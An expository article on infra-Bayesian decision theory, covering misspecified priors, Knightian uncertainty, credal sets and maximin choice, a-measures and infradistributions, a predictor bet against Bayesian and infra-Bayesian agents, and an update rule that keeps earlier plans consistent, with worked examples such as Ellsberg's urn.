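# Infra-Bayesian decision theory as a basis for formal world models in AI agents

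## Why an agent's model of the world is always incomplete

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief, decision and learning for agents that cannot describe their world completely. A conventional Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to complete candidate descriptions of the world. An infra-Bayesian agent may also hold partial descriptions, which fix some features of the world and leave the rest open. It values a plan under each description by the worst result that the description allows.

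Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, published the theory in 2020. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* describes five months of work that began as a short write-up of Kosoy's earlier posts on "incomplete models". The older mathematics did not work, and Kosoy found a more general version that did. The theory is one part of a programme that Kosoy first described in 2018 and restated in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). The programme aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, in which researchers could prove that an AI design is safe within a model and then argue only about the model's assumptions. From 2022, David "davidad" Dalrymple proposed a more concrete use for the mathematics, in a large, human-readable model of the world that AI systems would help write and developers would use to prove policies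 safe.

### Agents, environments and priors

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes actions, receives observations and has some reward to gain or lose. Its policy is the rule that turns the history so far into the next action, possibly with some randomness. The environment is the rule that determines the probability of each possible observation, given the history and the latest action.

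Suppose a bird has three levers, which release a seed with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. The best policy is to press the first lever every time. A bird that chooses levers at random gets a seed on about 57% of presses, so it averages about a third of a seed less per press than it would with the best policy. This difference is its regret, the reward an agent gives up relative to a stated benchmark.

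The bird does not know the three probabilities at first. A hypothesis is one candidate description of the environment, and a prior is the set of weights the agent gives its hypotheses before observing anything. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. A world model is the same kind of description on a larger scale, a formal account of how the world's state changes with actions and what the agent observes of it. Three numbers are enough to describe the levers, but a model of a power grid or an epidemic would be enormous.

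A setting is realizable if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Game theorists say that a prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives the true environment any positive weight. Under that condition, the classical merging of opinions theorem guarantees that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the path its policy takes, though the agent may still be wrong about what would have happened under another policy. If the true environment is not among the hypotheses, the setting is non-realizable and the prior is misspecified. Evidence cannot fix this, because Bayes' rule never raises a weight of zero. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP that the known guarantees for this case mostly require an ergodic environment, roughly one that settles into a stable statistical pattern, and that the interesting parts of the real world have not settled into one.

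### A coin that Laplace's rule never learns

The damage a misspecified prior does depends on the environment. Take an agent that watches an endless sequence of coin flips and assumes that the flips are independent, with a fixed but unknown bias, every bias being equally likely at the start. Laplace's rule of succession follows from those assumptions. After *N* flips with *h* heads, the probability of heads on the next flip is

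(*h* + 1) / (*N* + 2).

If the coin has a fixed bias, the rule's estimate converges to it. If the coin instead alternates strictly between heads and tails, the prior is misspecified, but this does little harm. After 100 flips the rule gives 51/102, exactly one half, and it stays close to one half from then on. Anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every flip, but one half is the best answer available to an agent that can only consider fixed biases.

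Now let the coin produce one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, each run twice as long as the last.

| Run just finished | Flips so far | Heads so far | Laplace's probability of heads | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 tails |
| 2 tails | 3 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4 heads |
| 4 heads | 7 | 5 | 6/9 = 2/3 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 15 | 5 | 6/17 ≈ 0.35 | 16 heads |
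| 16 heads | 31 | 21 | 22/33 = 2/3 | 32 tails |

At the end of every run, the rule favours the face that is about to stop coming up. It then keeps favouring the wrong face for the first three flips of the eight-flip run, the first five of the sixteen-flip run and the first eleven of the thirty-two-flip run. The share of each run that it gets wrong settles at about a third, however long the runs become.

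The agent grows more confident as it sees more flips. After 7 flips, its estimate of the coin's bias is 2/3 with a standard deviation of 0.15. After 2,047 flips, the estimate is again 2/3, but the standard deviation is 0.01. The next 2,048 flips are all tails and lower the estimate to 1/3, more than thirty of those standard deviations away. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes misspecified Bayesian agents like this one as "confidently wrong".

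Bayesian prediction keeps one guarantee even without realizability. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems that face agents inside their own environments, suggests treating each hypothesis as an expert whom the agent trusts to some degree. If the prior gives an expert weight *w*, the agent assigns any sequence of evidence at least *w* times the probability the expert assigns. The agent's total logarithmic loss can therefore exceed the expert's by at most log(1/*w*).

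A similar bound holds for Laplace's rule, which over *N* flips loses at most log₂(*N* + 1) bits more than the best fixed bias. Over the first 127 flips of the doubling coin, that is 7 bits. But doing nearly as well as the best expert helps little when all the experts are bad, and here even the best fixed bias loses about 0.92 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for blind guessing and none for a predictor that sees the pattern.

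Demski and Garrabrant also note that without realizability, an agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily wrong, and it may misidentify causes. The problem is worse for choosing actions than for predicting. Their standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, whose prior covers every computable environment and favours simple ones. AIXI's predictions have the bounded-loss property, but the existing proofs that it acts well assume that its prior covers the true environment.

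### Why the real world is never on the list

The most obvious obstacle to a complete model is the size of the world. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each must be simple enough for the agent to run. Diffractor and Vanessa write that if the environment takes more computation than the learning algorithm has, no easy-to-compute hypothesis can describe it perfectly. Kosoy said on AXRP that Bayesian agents hold a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity. Every hypothesis in the prior has low complexity, so the agent assigns probability one to the world having it too, which is false. Mainstream reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) has a similar premise: *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) builds on Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis" that the world is bigger than the agent.

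The world also contains the agent. A complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent itself and leave no room for everything else. An agent therefore cannot specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself, a limit that infra-Bayesian writers call irreflexivity. This means that an agent planning to rewrite its own code has to plan with an imperfect model of that code. Self-reference adds a logical problem to the problem of size. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a mapmaker who must draw the final route of an unfinished road, but the builders read the map and deliberately build a different route, so any map the mapmaker draws will be wrong.

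An agent's model is also incomplete because its environment contains other agents that predict it and adapt to it. Human drivers anticipate the driving style of an autonomous car, and people adapt to what they know of a recommendation system. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob does the same to her, then Alice is simulating Bob simulating Alice, and the computation never ends. Kosoy treats predictors as a special case of non-realizability because an agent that faces a perfect predictor of itself cannot also predict the predictor.

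Some theorists get round the self-reference with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. This would normally lead to contradiction, since a program could ask what it was about to do and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids this by answering at random in exactly those cases. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses such oracles to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses of Bayesian players who hold beliefs over that same class. The players can therefore assign positive probability to one another's true behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to agents that predict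 their own actions along with everything else, and so treat themselves as part of the universe they are learning about.

These results prove that an agent can have a grain of truth even though it is part of its own world, but they do not provide one for any machine that could be built. The strategies that Wyeth and colleagues construct are limit-computable, which means that a program can approximate them ever more closely, but no one can know how close it has come. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also objects that many reflective oracles exist and the solution works only if all the agents use the same one, as though a central authority had designed them to be compatible.

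Another objection concerns the argument from computational difficulty. In a comment on an introduction to infra-Bayesianism, Pathak asked when a learner needs to simulate its hypotheses exactly. Suppose an unknown function assigns a number to every graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines), and the learner has two hypotheses: the number is either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other, or the size of the largest group with no joins at all. Computing either quantity is intractable for large graphs in general. Yet a learner that can choose its own test cases can distinguish the hypotheses with one test. It draws *n* points, joins every pair and asks for the number. An answer of *n* confirms the first hypothesis, and an answer of 1 confirms the second. Pathak concluded that the difficulty of learning must come from the complexity of the whole class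 of hypotheses, not of its individual members.

The reply in the same thread granted the point but called it mostly immaterial, because outside contrived examples, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. It added that a useful class would have to be one that people can write down without already knowing everything about the universe, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe, and that it seems extremely implausible that any class meets all three conditions. This is a judgement of plausibility, whereas the slogan about irreflexivity had sounded like a theorem, and Pathak deserves credit for drawing it out. Pathak's example is also limited, because the learner finds out which function it faces but still cannot compute that function on the next large graph, so an agent in its place would lack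 the predictions it needs to act.

### Knightian uncertainty

An agent without a complete description of the world needs a way to represent an incomplete one. The theory rests on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that one can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind that one cannot. A roulette wheel, for example, involves risk. Under Knightian uncertainty, the agent assigns no probabilities because it has, as Aryal and colleagues put it, no grounds for constructing a prior.

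Kosoy's example is an infinite string of bits. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0, with no assumption about the odd ones. Representing ignorance of the odd bits as fair coin flips would be a strong claim, because the agent would then be practically certain that close to half of the first million odd bits will be 1s and that nobody will find a simple pattern in them. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis avoids this claim by keeping every probability distribution under which the even bits are 0. Such a set of distributions is called a credal set. It allows the odd bits to be any sequence, including one that no computer could produce.

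The doubling coin shows what an agent can gain this way. Suppose the agent uses the partial hypothesis that, from the second flip on, every run of the same face lasts at least two flips. This hypothesis doesn't specify when the coin will switch, so most flips remain unpredictable. But each time the coin switches, the agent can safely bet that the new face will come up again, whereas Laplace's rule still favours the old face after the first flip of every long run.

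An agent that uses partial hypotheses still needs at least one of them to be true. It keeps a prior over many of them and can exploit only the properties that the world really has. But the prior no longer has to include an exact description of the universe, only some true and usable facts about it. A vaguer hypothesis is easier for the world to satisfy, but it gives the agent less guidance on how to act.

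### From partial beliefs to a safety proof

Dalrymple's proposal asks for much more than a string of bits, and the work of building such a model falls into steps, most of which depend on earlier ones:

1. Represent beliefs that leave parts of the world open, and choose actions on the strength of them.
2. Revise those beliefs on new evidence without contradicting plans made earlier.
3. Model predictors that respond to the agent's policy, and decide whether the agent itself appears inside the model.
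4. Establish what such an agent can learn, in theory and in a small working program.
5. Choose a language in which people can write models of different subjects and join them together.
6. Grow the model, with AI systems drafting parts of it and people reviewing them.
7. Check the model against the world.
8. Prove that a policy is safe in every world the model allows.

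## Representing beliefs as sets of probability distributions

A belief can leave part of the world unspecified, but it must still be exact enough for an agent to calculate with. The standard test case is an urn described by the economist Daniel Ellsberg in 1961. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion that the player does not know. The player bets on a colour or a pair of colours, draws one ball and wins $1 if it matches the bet.

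Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and also prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. Both choices make sense for someone who wants to know the odds, but no single probability distribution supports both. If a player chooses based on the odds, the first preference implies that they think red is more probable than black, while the second implies the reverse, because yellow adds the same probability to both bets.

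### Credal sets and lower expectations

The way out is a credal set that keeps every distribution that fits what the player knows. If *q* is the probability of black, its members are

*p*(red) = 1/3, *p*(black) = *q*, *p*(yellow) = 2/3 − *q*, for every *q* from 0 to 2/3.

A credal set must also be closed and convex. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. The physical urn allows only 61 values of *q*, one for each possible number of black balls, and convexity adds every value in between. The added distributions don't change the worst-case expected value, because averaging two distributions never gives an expected value below the lower of the two. A set is closed if it includes its boundary. If *q* had to be greater than 0, the probability of black could get arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it, so a bet on black would have no worst case.

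Write *p*(*f*) for the expected value of a reward *f* under the distribution *p*. The lower expectation of *f* over a credal set *C* is

L(*f*) = the minimum of *p*(*f*) over all *p* in *C*,

and the upper expectation is the corresponding maximum. For the urn they come out as follows.

| Bet | Expected win | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Worst urn for the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | all equal |
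| Black | *q* | 0 | 2/3 | no black balls |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | all equal |
| Red or yellow | 1 − *q* | 1/3 | 1 | no yellow balls |

Lower expectations do not add up as probabilities do. A bet on black has a lower expectation of 0, and so does a bet on yellow, but a bet on black-or-yellow has a lower expectation of 2/3. The worst urn for a bet on black is the best urn for a bet on yellow, so the unknown proportion does not change the expected payoff of holding both bets.

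When there are finitely many outcomes, linear programming finds L(*f*) efficiently. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) also gives the formula for recovering *C* from L. *C* contains exactly those distributions *p* for which *p*(*f*) ≥ L(*f*) for every *f*, so the set and the complete list of its lower expectations hold the same information. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) notes that a set with one member gives ordinary expected utility, and the set of all distributions expresses complete ignorance. Most useful beliefs lie in between, such as the belief that a coin's probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7.

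### Choosing by the worst case

Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the option with the highest lower expectation. In Ellsberg's urn, it picks red over black (lower expectations of 1/3 and 0) and black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow (2/3 and 1/3), a pair of choices that no single distribution could support.

An agent that acts over time chooses a policy, and the policy affects what happens. Its credal set must therefore depend on the policy π, and the rule becomes

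choose π to maximise the minimum of *p*(*r*) over all *p* in *C*(π),

where *r* is the total reward. Diffractor and Vanessa give the name Murphy to whatever force picks the worst member of the set. The value the rule calculates is a guarantee. If the true distribution is in *C*(π), the agent's expected reward is at least the lower expectation, and an agent that faces no real adversary will usually do better.

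A list of possible environments can contain entries that make no difference. Suppose the agent presses one of two buttons and a light turns green or red. One environment always gives green and another always gives red. Now add a third, in which the left button gives green and the right button gives red. An agent that presses left could already get green from the first environment, and one that presses right could already get red from the second, so the agent cannot tell under either policy whether the third is on the list. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore take the map from policies to sets, rather than a list of environments, as the basic object and call it a belief function.

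Maximin is one of several rules for choosing with a credal set. A stricter rule ranks one option above another only if the first has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Under that rule red and black are incomparable, since black is better if more than 30 balls are black and worse if fewer are. This arguably reflects what the player knows more accurately, but a machine that has to act still needs a way to choose. Maximin always provides a ranking, though there is disagreement about whether that ranking is too cautious.

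### Ranges in place of single numbers

For a larger model, the modeller will seldom know the exact boundary of the credal set. *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) addresses this with domain theory, the branch of mathematics that studies computing with partial information. It orders credal sets by how much information they hold, so a smaller set ranks above a larger one that contains it. The map from a credal set to its lower and upper probabilities is continuous with respect to this order. A program can therefore start with a crude set known to contain the right one and refine it repeatedly, and the bounds will only tighten. If the crude set is a polytope (the many-dimensional version of a polygon), the program only needs to check its corners.

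Their medical example gives a sense of how wide honest bounds can be. A disease affects between 1% and 5% of people. A test detects between 85% and 95% of cases and correctly clears between 90% and 99% of healthy people. For a patient who tests positive, Bayes' rule with the midpoints gives a 33.6% chance of disease. That chance rises with the prevalence and the detection rate and falls as the test becomes more prone to false alarms, so the extremes lie at the corners of the ranges:

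lowest: 0.01 × 0.85 / (0.01 × 0.85 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 7.9%

highest: 0.05 × 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 83.3%.

Edalat and colleagues also allow events with blurred edges, each described by a set of cases that definitely count and a set that definitely do not. In an example with a faulty sensor, they bound a conditional probability between 0.1 and 0.7. These bounds are valid, but the upper one is slightly loose, because the probability never exceeds 0.625 for any sharp event that fits the description.

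The medical figures also show that a maximin decision can depend on how outcomes are scored, even when the difference treatment makes to each patient stays the same. Suppose that treating a sick patient scores 4, treating a healthy one scores −1, and not treating scores 0. The Bayesian doctor treats at 33.6%. The maximin doctor declines because the expected score for treatment is −0.6 at the low end of the range, 7.9%. Now suppose that an untreated sick patient scores −4, a treated healthy one scores −1, and everyone else scores 0. Treatment still makes a difference of +4 to the sick and −1 to the healthy, so the Bayesian doctor's decision stays the same. But the worst expected score is now −3.3 without treatment, at 83.3%, and −0.9 with treatment, at 7.9%, so the maximin doctor treats.

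Subtracting a baseline that varies with the unknown facts never changes which policy has the higher ordinary expected value, but it can change which has the better worst case. Someone building a model for a maximin agent must score whole outcomes, because scoring improvements over what would have happened anyway can lead to a different policy.

### Weighted mixtures and Knightian unions

A modeller with several candidate hypotheses can combine them in two ways. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be the lower expectations under each. A weighted mixture gives hypothesis *i* a weight *wᵢ*, with the weights summing to 1, and values a reward at

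*w*₁L₁(*f*) + *w*₂L₂(*f*) + ...

Aryal and colleagues define the mixture as the set of all weighted averages that take one member from each hypothesis's set. A Knightian union pools the sets without weights, and the value of a reward *f* is then the smallest of L₁(*f*), L₂(*f*) and so on.

A discussion under Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction shows how differently the two behave. A gambler is choosing between slot machines, and a meteor might come through the ceiling at any moment. If nothing strange happens, the good machine pays 10 and the bad one pays 6. Under the hypothesis "anything could happen", both have a lower expectation of 0. With weights of 95% and 5% on these hypotheses, the machines score 9.5 and 5.7, so the gambler plays the good one. The "anything could happen" hypothesis doesn't affect the choice because it gives both machines the same value. A hypothesis under which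 everything turns out wonderfully whatever the gambler does wouldn't affect it either.

Under a Knightian union, both machines score 0, so the gambler has no reason to prefer either. The union leads to a worse choice if some other option keeps its value when the meteor hits, such as one commenter's example of saying tearful goodbyes. If goodbyes are worth 1 whether or not the meteor hits, they score 1 under the union while the good machine scores 0, so the gambler says goodbye instead of playing. Under the mixture, goodbyes still score 1 but the good machine scores 9.5, so the gambler plays it.

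Weights are appropriate where something supports them, such as a record of frequencies or a known random mechanism. They are also useful over partial hypotheses for which no frequencies exist. There, the weights roughly set how much worse the agent may do under complicated hypotheses than under simple ones. They are not quite the probabilities of rival theories, because several partial hypotheses can be true of the same world at once. A union is better where nothing supports a weight, where another agent may pick the alternative after studying the policy, or where a safety requirement must hold in every alternative. The modeller should keep far-fetched possibilities out of a union unless the agent ought to act as though they might be true, because one component in which no policy does well can erase all the guidance in the rest.

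When the two operations are nested, the modeller must also record which unknowns are shared. A player who bets $1 on black and $1 on yellow has a guaranteed expected win of 2/3 if both bets are on the same draw from Ellsberg's urn, but 0 if they are on draws from two different urns of unknown composition. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) handles this by giving each source of Knightian uncertainty a name, which the programming language tracks.

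### A-measures and infradistributions

Credal sets are enough for an agent that makes one plan and follows it, but not for an agent that revises its beliefs along the way. Diffractor and Vanessa could not find a good update rule for a plain set of environments, and they concluded that two more pieces of information must be kept with each distribution. The first is the probability that the distribution gave to what the agent has seen, which may differ across the set. The second is the value that the agent's plan had on the branches that the observation has ruled out.

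An a-measure carries both. It is a pair (λμ, *b*), where μ is a probability distribution, λ ≥ 0 is a scale and *b* ≥ 0 is a constant offset, and it values a reward at

λμ(*f*) + *b*.

If a game ends at once with probability 1/4, giving the player the maximum prize of 1, and otherwise continues according to μ, the corresponding a-measure has λ = 3/4 and *b* = 1/4. A credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every *b* is 0.

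An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that meets several conditions, and its lower expectation L(*f*) is the smallest value that any member gives *f*. The set must be closed and convex, for the same reasons as a credal set. It must also be upper-complete, meaning that if it contains (λμ, *b*), it also contains λμ with every larger offset. Raising an offset can never create a new worst case, so these additions leave L unchanged. They give each belief a single standard form, so any two different infradistributions give different values to some reward. Only the minimal points, whose offsets cannot be lowered without leaving the set, are needed to compute L. Aryal and colleagues' program stores only the corners of the set of minimal points, which keeps the representation finite.

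The last condition, normalisation, requires L(0) = 0 and L(1) = 1, so a guaranteed reward of 0 or 1 is valued at exactly that amount. For the set, this means that some member has *b* = 0, every member has λ + *b* ≥ 1, and at least one has λ + *b* = 1. When there are infinitely many outcomes, a further technical condition prevents the worst-case value from depending appreciably on arbitrarily remote outcomes.

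The same object has a second description that does not mention sets. One can start from a function L that assigns a value to every reward and require that it is

- monotone, so that a reward that is at least as good in every outcome never gets a lower value;
- concave, so that a blend of two rewards is worth at least the same blend of their values;
- normalised, as above, and suitably continuous.

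These functions correspond one-to-one with infradistributions by a duality theorem, which extends the earlier correspondence between credal sets and lower expectations.

Ellsberg's urn illustrates concavity. Betting 50 cents on black and 50 cents on yellow has a lower expectation of 1/3, whereas a one-dollar bet on either colour alone has a lower expectation of 0, so the average of those two is 0. Under an ordinary probability distribution, the average would equal the expectation of the combined bet, because expected values are linear. Infra-Bayesian theory relaxes linearity to concavity and keeps most of the rest of probability theory. A modeller can describe a belief as a set of distributions or as a lower-expectation function. Mixtures and unions are easiest to compute as averages and minimums of functions, while the set makes it easier to see what the belief allows.

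### Crisp, homogeneous and cohomogeneous beliefs

Three subclasses of infradistributions have properties that a modeller may want. In the table, *a* stands for any non-negative number and *c* for any constant.

| Kind | Minimal points | Rule for calculating |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp | λ = 1 and *b* = 0 | L(*c* + *af*) = *c* + *a*L(*f*) |
| Homogeneous | *b* = 0 | L(*af*) = *a*L(*f*) |
| Cohomogeneous | λ + *b* = 1 | L(1 + *af*) = 1 − *a* + *a*L(1 + *f*) |

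Crisp infradistributions are the same as credal sets. They are the easiest infradistributions to interpret, since each one means that the true distribution lies in a certain set. They are also convenient for agents that collect rewards over time. Reward already received is a constant and a discount on future reward is a scale factor, so the agent can take both out of the calculation and plan from its current situation. *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (2026) uses the word "infradistributions" more narrowly, for only the crisp ones, which it defines as convex closed sets of distributions.

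A homogeneous infradistribution has no offsets, but its scales may differ, so it can represent some possibilities as less plausible than others without giving them probabilities. Take two outcomes, 0 and 1, and the belief L(*f*) = min(3*f*(0), *f*(1)). Outcome 0 sets the worst case only if its reward is less than a third of the reward in outcome 1. Suppose a player has 50 cents and can bet any part of it on outcome 1 at even odds. Staking *x* dollars is worth min(3(0.5 − *x*), 0.5 + *x*), which is highest at *x* = 0.25, so the player stakes half the money. With a crisp belief, the lower expectation of a single bet is linear in the stake, so the player can always do best by staking either everything or nothing.

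The guarantee in this example also depends on the true distribution. The chosen stake is worth 0.75 under the belief, and this value guarantees the player 75 cents if outcome 1 is certain but only a third of that, 25 cents, if outcome 0 is certain. A crisp belief gives the same guarantee for every distribution in its set and no guarantee for distributions outside it. A belief that is not crisp can therefore be read as a fuzzy set, to which distributions belong in varying degrees.

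Cohomogeneous beliefs generalise the game that might end early. Each minimal point describes a world that continues with probability λ and otherwise has already given the agent the maximum reward of 1. The argument for using these beliefs is based on how they update. They stay cohomogeneous when the agent updates by assuming that everything went well on the branches it did not observe, whereas homogeneous beliefs stay homogeneous when it assumes that everything there went badly. If the agent assumes those branches went badly, its worst case tends to come from the distributions that made the observation least likely, which are usually the ones it should now take least seriously. The worst case tends to come from the distributions that made the observation most likely if the agent assumes those branches went well.

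Kosoy has written that it is not yet clear which class of beliefs the theory needs. Work on agents that are part of the physical world supports using cohomogeneous beliefs, while the first results on learning suggest using a class narrower than crisp beliefs. Crisp beliefs have an advantage for models that people have to review, since a reviewer can at least ask whether the true distribution is in the set.

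### The two-question bet

The examples so far show that a credal set can represent what a single distribution cannot. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a bet to argue for a stronger claim, that an agent with a single distribution will lose money where an agent with a credal set will not. The bet involves two yes-or-no questions, and each of the four combinations of answers has probability 1/4. Omega, who is good at predicting both the true answers and the agent's bets, chooses which question to ask. The agent can bet on yes, bet on no or refuse. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

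Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bet has no influence on the true answer. Each bet seems to him to be worth ½ × 1.10 − ½ × 1 = $0.05, so he always bets. But whichever answers he would give, he is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and in every other case Omega can ask one that he will get wrong. His average result is

¼ × 1.10 − ¾ × 1 = −$0.475 a round.

Bob still wins about one round in four, so his loss becomes certain only over many rounds. He loses slightly on average even if Omega picks the question against him in only one round in ten and chooses it by a coin toss in the others.

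Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, keeps the same probabilities for the answers but assumes nothing about how Omega chooses. Her credal set contains a distribution for every way the choice could depend on the answers. If she plans to bet on both questions, her expected payoff under the worst distribution is −$0.475. If she plans to bet on only one, it is −$0.50, because Omega might ask that question only when she is wrong about it. Refusing both bets pays $0 under every distribution, so she declines under the maximin rule.

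A Bayesian with the right prior can also avoid the loss. Suppose Bob's single distribution includes Omega's strategy, and he compares whole policies before Omega asks anything. He calculates that any policy of always betting is worth −$0.475 and that refusing is worth $0, so he declines. In his model, his policy influences Omega's prediction, and the prediction and the true answers together influence which question Omega asks. His bets would often lose because Omega selects the questions this way, even though betting never influences the answer. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* therefore goes too far in objecting that a Bayesian can avoid the loss only by dropping the assumption that his bet does not influence the answer, and so accepting an odd picture of causes.

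A Bayesian fares worse if he waits until he hears the question and then considers only what his bet will cause. If Bob thinks Omega expects him to say yes, no looks like the better bet, but if he thinks Omega expects no, yes looks better. If he considers both predictions equally likely, both bets look favourable and he takes one. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) argues against this way of choosing. It describes a single choice in which causal decision theory, which values an act only by its causal effects, leads an agent to lose money in expectation, then extends the example to a series of choices. The two-question bet is the same kind of example. It is an argument against any agent that ignores how a predictor selects its opportunities, whether or not the agent is Bayesian.

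The credal set still has an advantage, though a smaller one. Bob needs a prior that covers Omega's strategy, which may be too complex for him to model. He could learn from his losses, but Omega could let him win for a while and then change tactics. Ingrid's guarantee holds however the question is chosen, but she gives up an average of 5 cents a round when the questioner is honest. Her protection also depends on the modeller having thought to leave Omega's choice open in her hypothesis, and a modeller with the same suspicion could have given Bob a more wary prior.

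The result also depends on Ingrid having no source of randomness hidden from Omega. If she could toss a fair coin after hearing the question, and Omega could not foresee the toss, she would be right half the time whatever Omega asked, and betting would earn her 5 cents a round. Diffractor and Vanessa rule this out by using deterministic policies. They treat any random number generator as part of the environment, where it may be biased or readable by a predictor.

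### The debt to imprecise probability

Little of the basic machinery is new, and a critic could fairly describe infra-Bayesianism, as presented so far, as imprecise probability with new names. Isaac Levi developed credal sets as a representation of belief in 1980, and Peter Walley's 1991 textbook built a theory of statistics on lower expectations. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) cites both in describing credal sets as a standard way to represent imprecise information. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for maximin choice over a set of priors in 1989.

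Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, the founders of infra-Bayesianism, present it as building on imprecise probability, though they worked out parts of it independently before finding the earlier literature. In their early technical posts, they listed the offsets, and the consistent update rule that the offsets make possible, among the main innovations. Kosoy later acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent update rule in 1993, expressed in terms of preferences between actions. Kosoy considers the main novelty to be the combination of imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory, and what follows from it, such as the treatment of predictors.

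Even this claim is too broad, because other researchers have joined parts of the two fields. In robust Markov decision processes, studied since at least 2005, agents plan for the worst environment in a set of possible ones. Aryal and colleagues say this differs from infra-Bayesianism because those environments usually respond to the agent's actions and not to its policy. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) uses credal sets to describe how data may vary between training and deployment, and derives error bounds with and without realizability. Its learners fit models to training sets, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent has to explore an environment and is affected by the results of its actions. Kosoy's programme is distinctive in trying to prove that an agent can learn partial hypotheses by acting in a world that may be predicting it.

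## Updating on evidence without contradicting earlier plans

An agent that plans with a credal set also has to revise the set when evidence arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the standard rule, which is to discard any distribution that assigns the evidence probability zero and apply Bayes' rule to each of the others. An agent that combines this seemingly natural extension of Bayesian updating with the maximin rule can abandon a good plan after learning something it had already allowed for in the plan.

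### How conditioning breaks a plan

Take Ellsberg's urn again, in which a third of the balls are red and *q* is the unknown probability of black. Suppose a host draws a ball, hides it and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the player wins $1. Otherwise, the player must bet on red or black and wins $1 if the bet is correct.

Before the draw, planning to say "black" amounts to betting on black or yellow, and planning to say "red" amounts to betting on red or yellow. The lower expectations are 2/3 for "black" and 1/3 for "red", so the player plans to say "black".

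The host then announces that the ball is not yellow. Bayes' rule gives red a probability of (1/3) / (1/3 + *q*), which ranges from 1/3 to 1 across the set, and black a probability between 0 and 2/3. The lower probabilities are 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the player switches to red. But the plan already specified what to do after this announcement. A player who always switches is in effect betting on red or yellow from the start, which cuts the guarantee from 2/3 to 1/3. Such a player would even pay 10 cents to switch, which lowers the guarantee to 23 cents.

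Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. It arises here because the worst urn for a bet on black is one with no black balls. In that urn the ball would have been yellow two times in three, and the player would have won. The player counted those wins when making the original plan, but conditioning discards them.

### The infra-Bayesian update

The infra-Bayesian rule keeps them. It works on a-measures, the scaled distributions with offsets. Let *E* be the observation, and let *g* be the reward the agent would have received on each outcome outside *E*. The update has three steps:

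1. Restrict each measure to *E* without rescaling it, so that its total still records how probable it made the observation.
2. Add to each offset the expected value of *g* on the part of the measure just removed.
3. Renormalise the whole set together. Subtract one constant from every offset and divide everything by one number, so that rewards of 0 and 1 again have lower expectations of 0 and 1.

In the urn, *g* is 1, because yellow always wins. After the first two steps, the member with parameter *q* has weight 1/3 on red, weight *q* on black and an offset of 2/3 − *q*. The two bets are worth

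black: *q* + (2/3 − *q*) = 2/3 for every *q*

red: 1/3 + (2/3 − *q*) = 1 − *q*, which is at least 1/3.

The third step changes nothing because these numbers are already normalised. Black is still better than red, by 2/3 to 1/3, so the plan stays the same after the announcement.

The same rule has a short form in terms of lower expectations. Write L(*f*, *g*) for the original lower expectation of a reward that equals *f* on *E* and *g* elsewhere. The updated value of *f* is

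L′(*f*) = [L(*f*, *g*) − L(0, *g*)] / [L(1, *g*) − L(0, *g*)].

Rearranging gives

L(*f*, *g*) = L(0, *g*) + [L(1, *g*) − L(0, *g*)] × L′(*f*).

The left side is the value the agent assigned to the whole plan at the start. On the right, only L′(*f*) depends on what the agent does after the observation. So as long as the bracketed quantity is positive, the agent ranks its options after the observation in the same order as it ranked the corresponding whole plans before.

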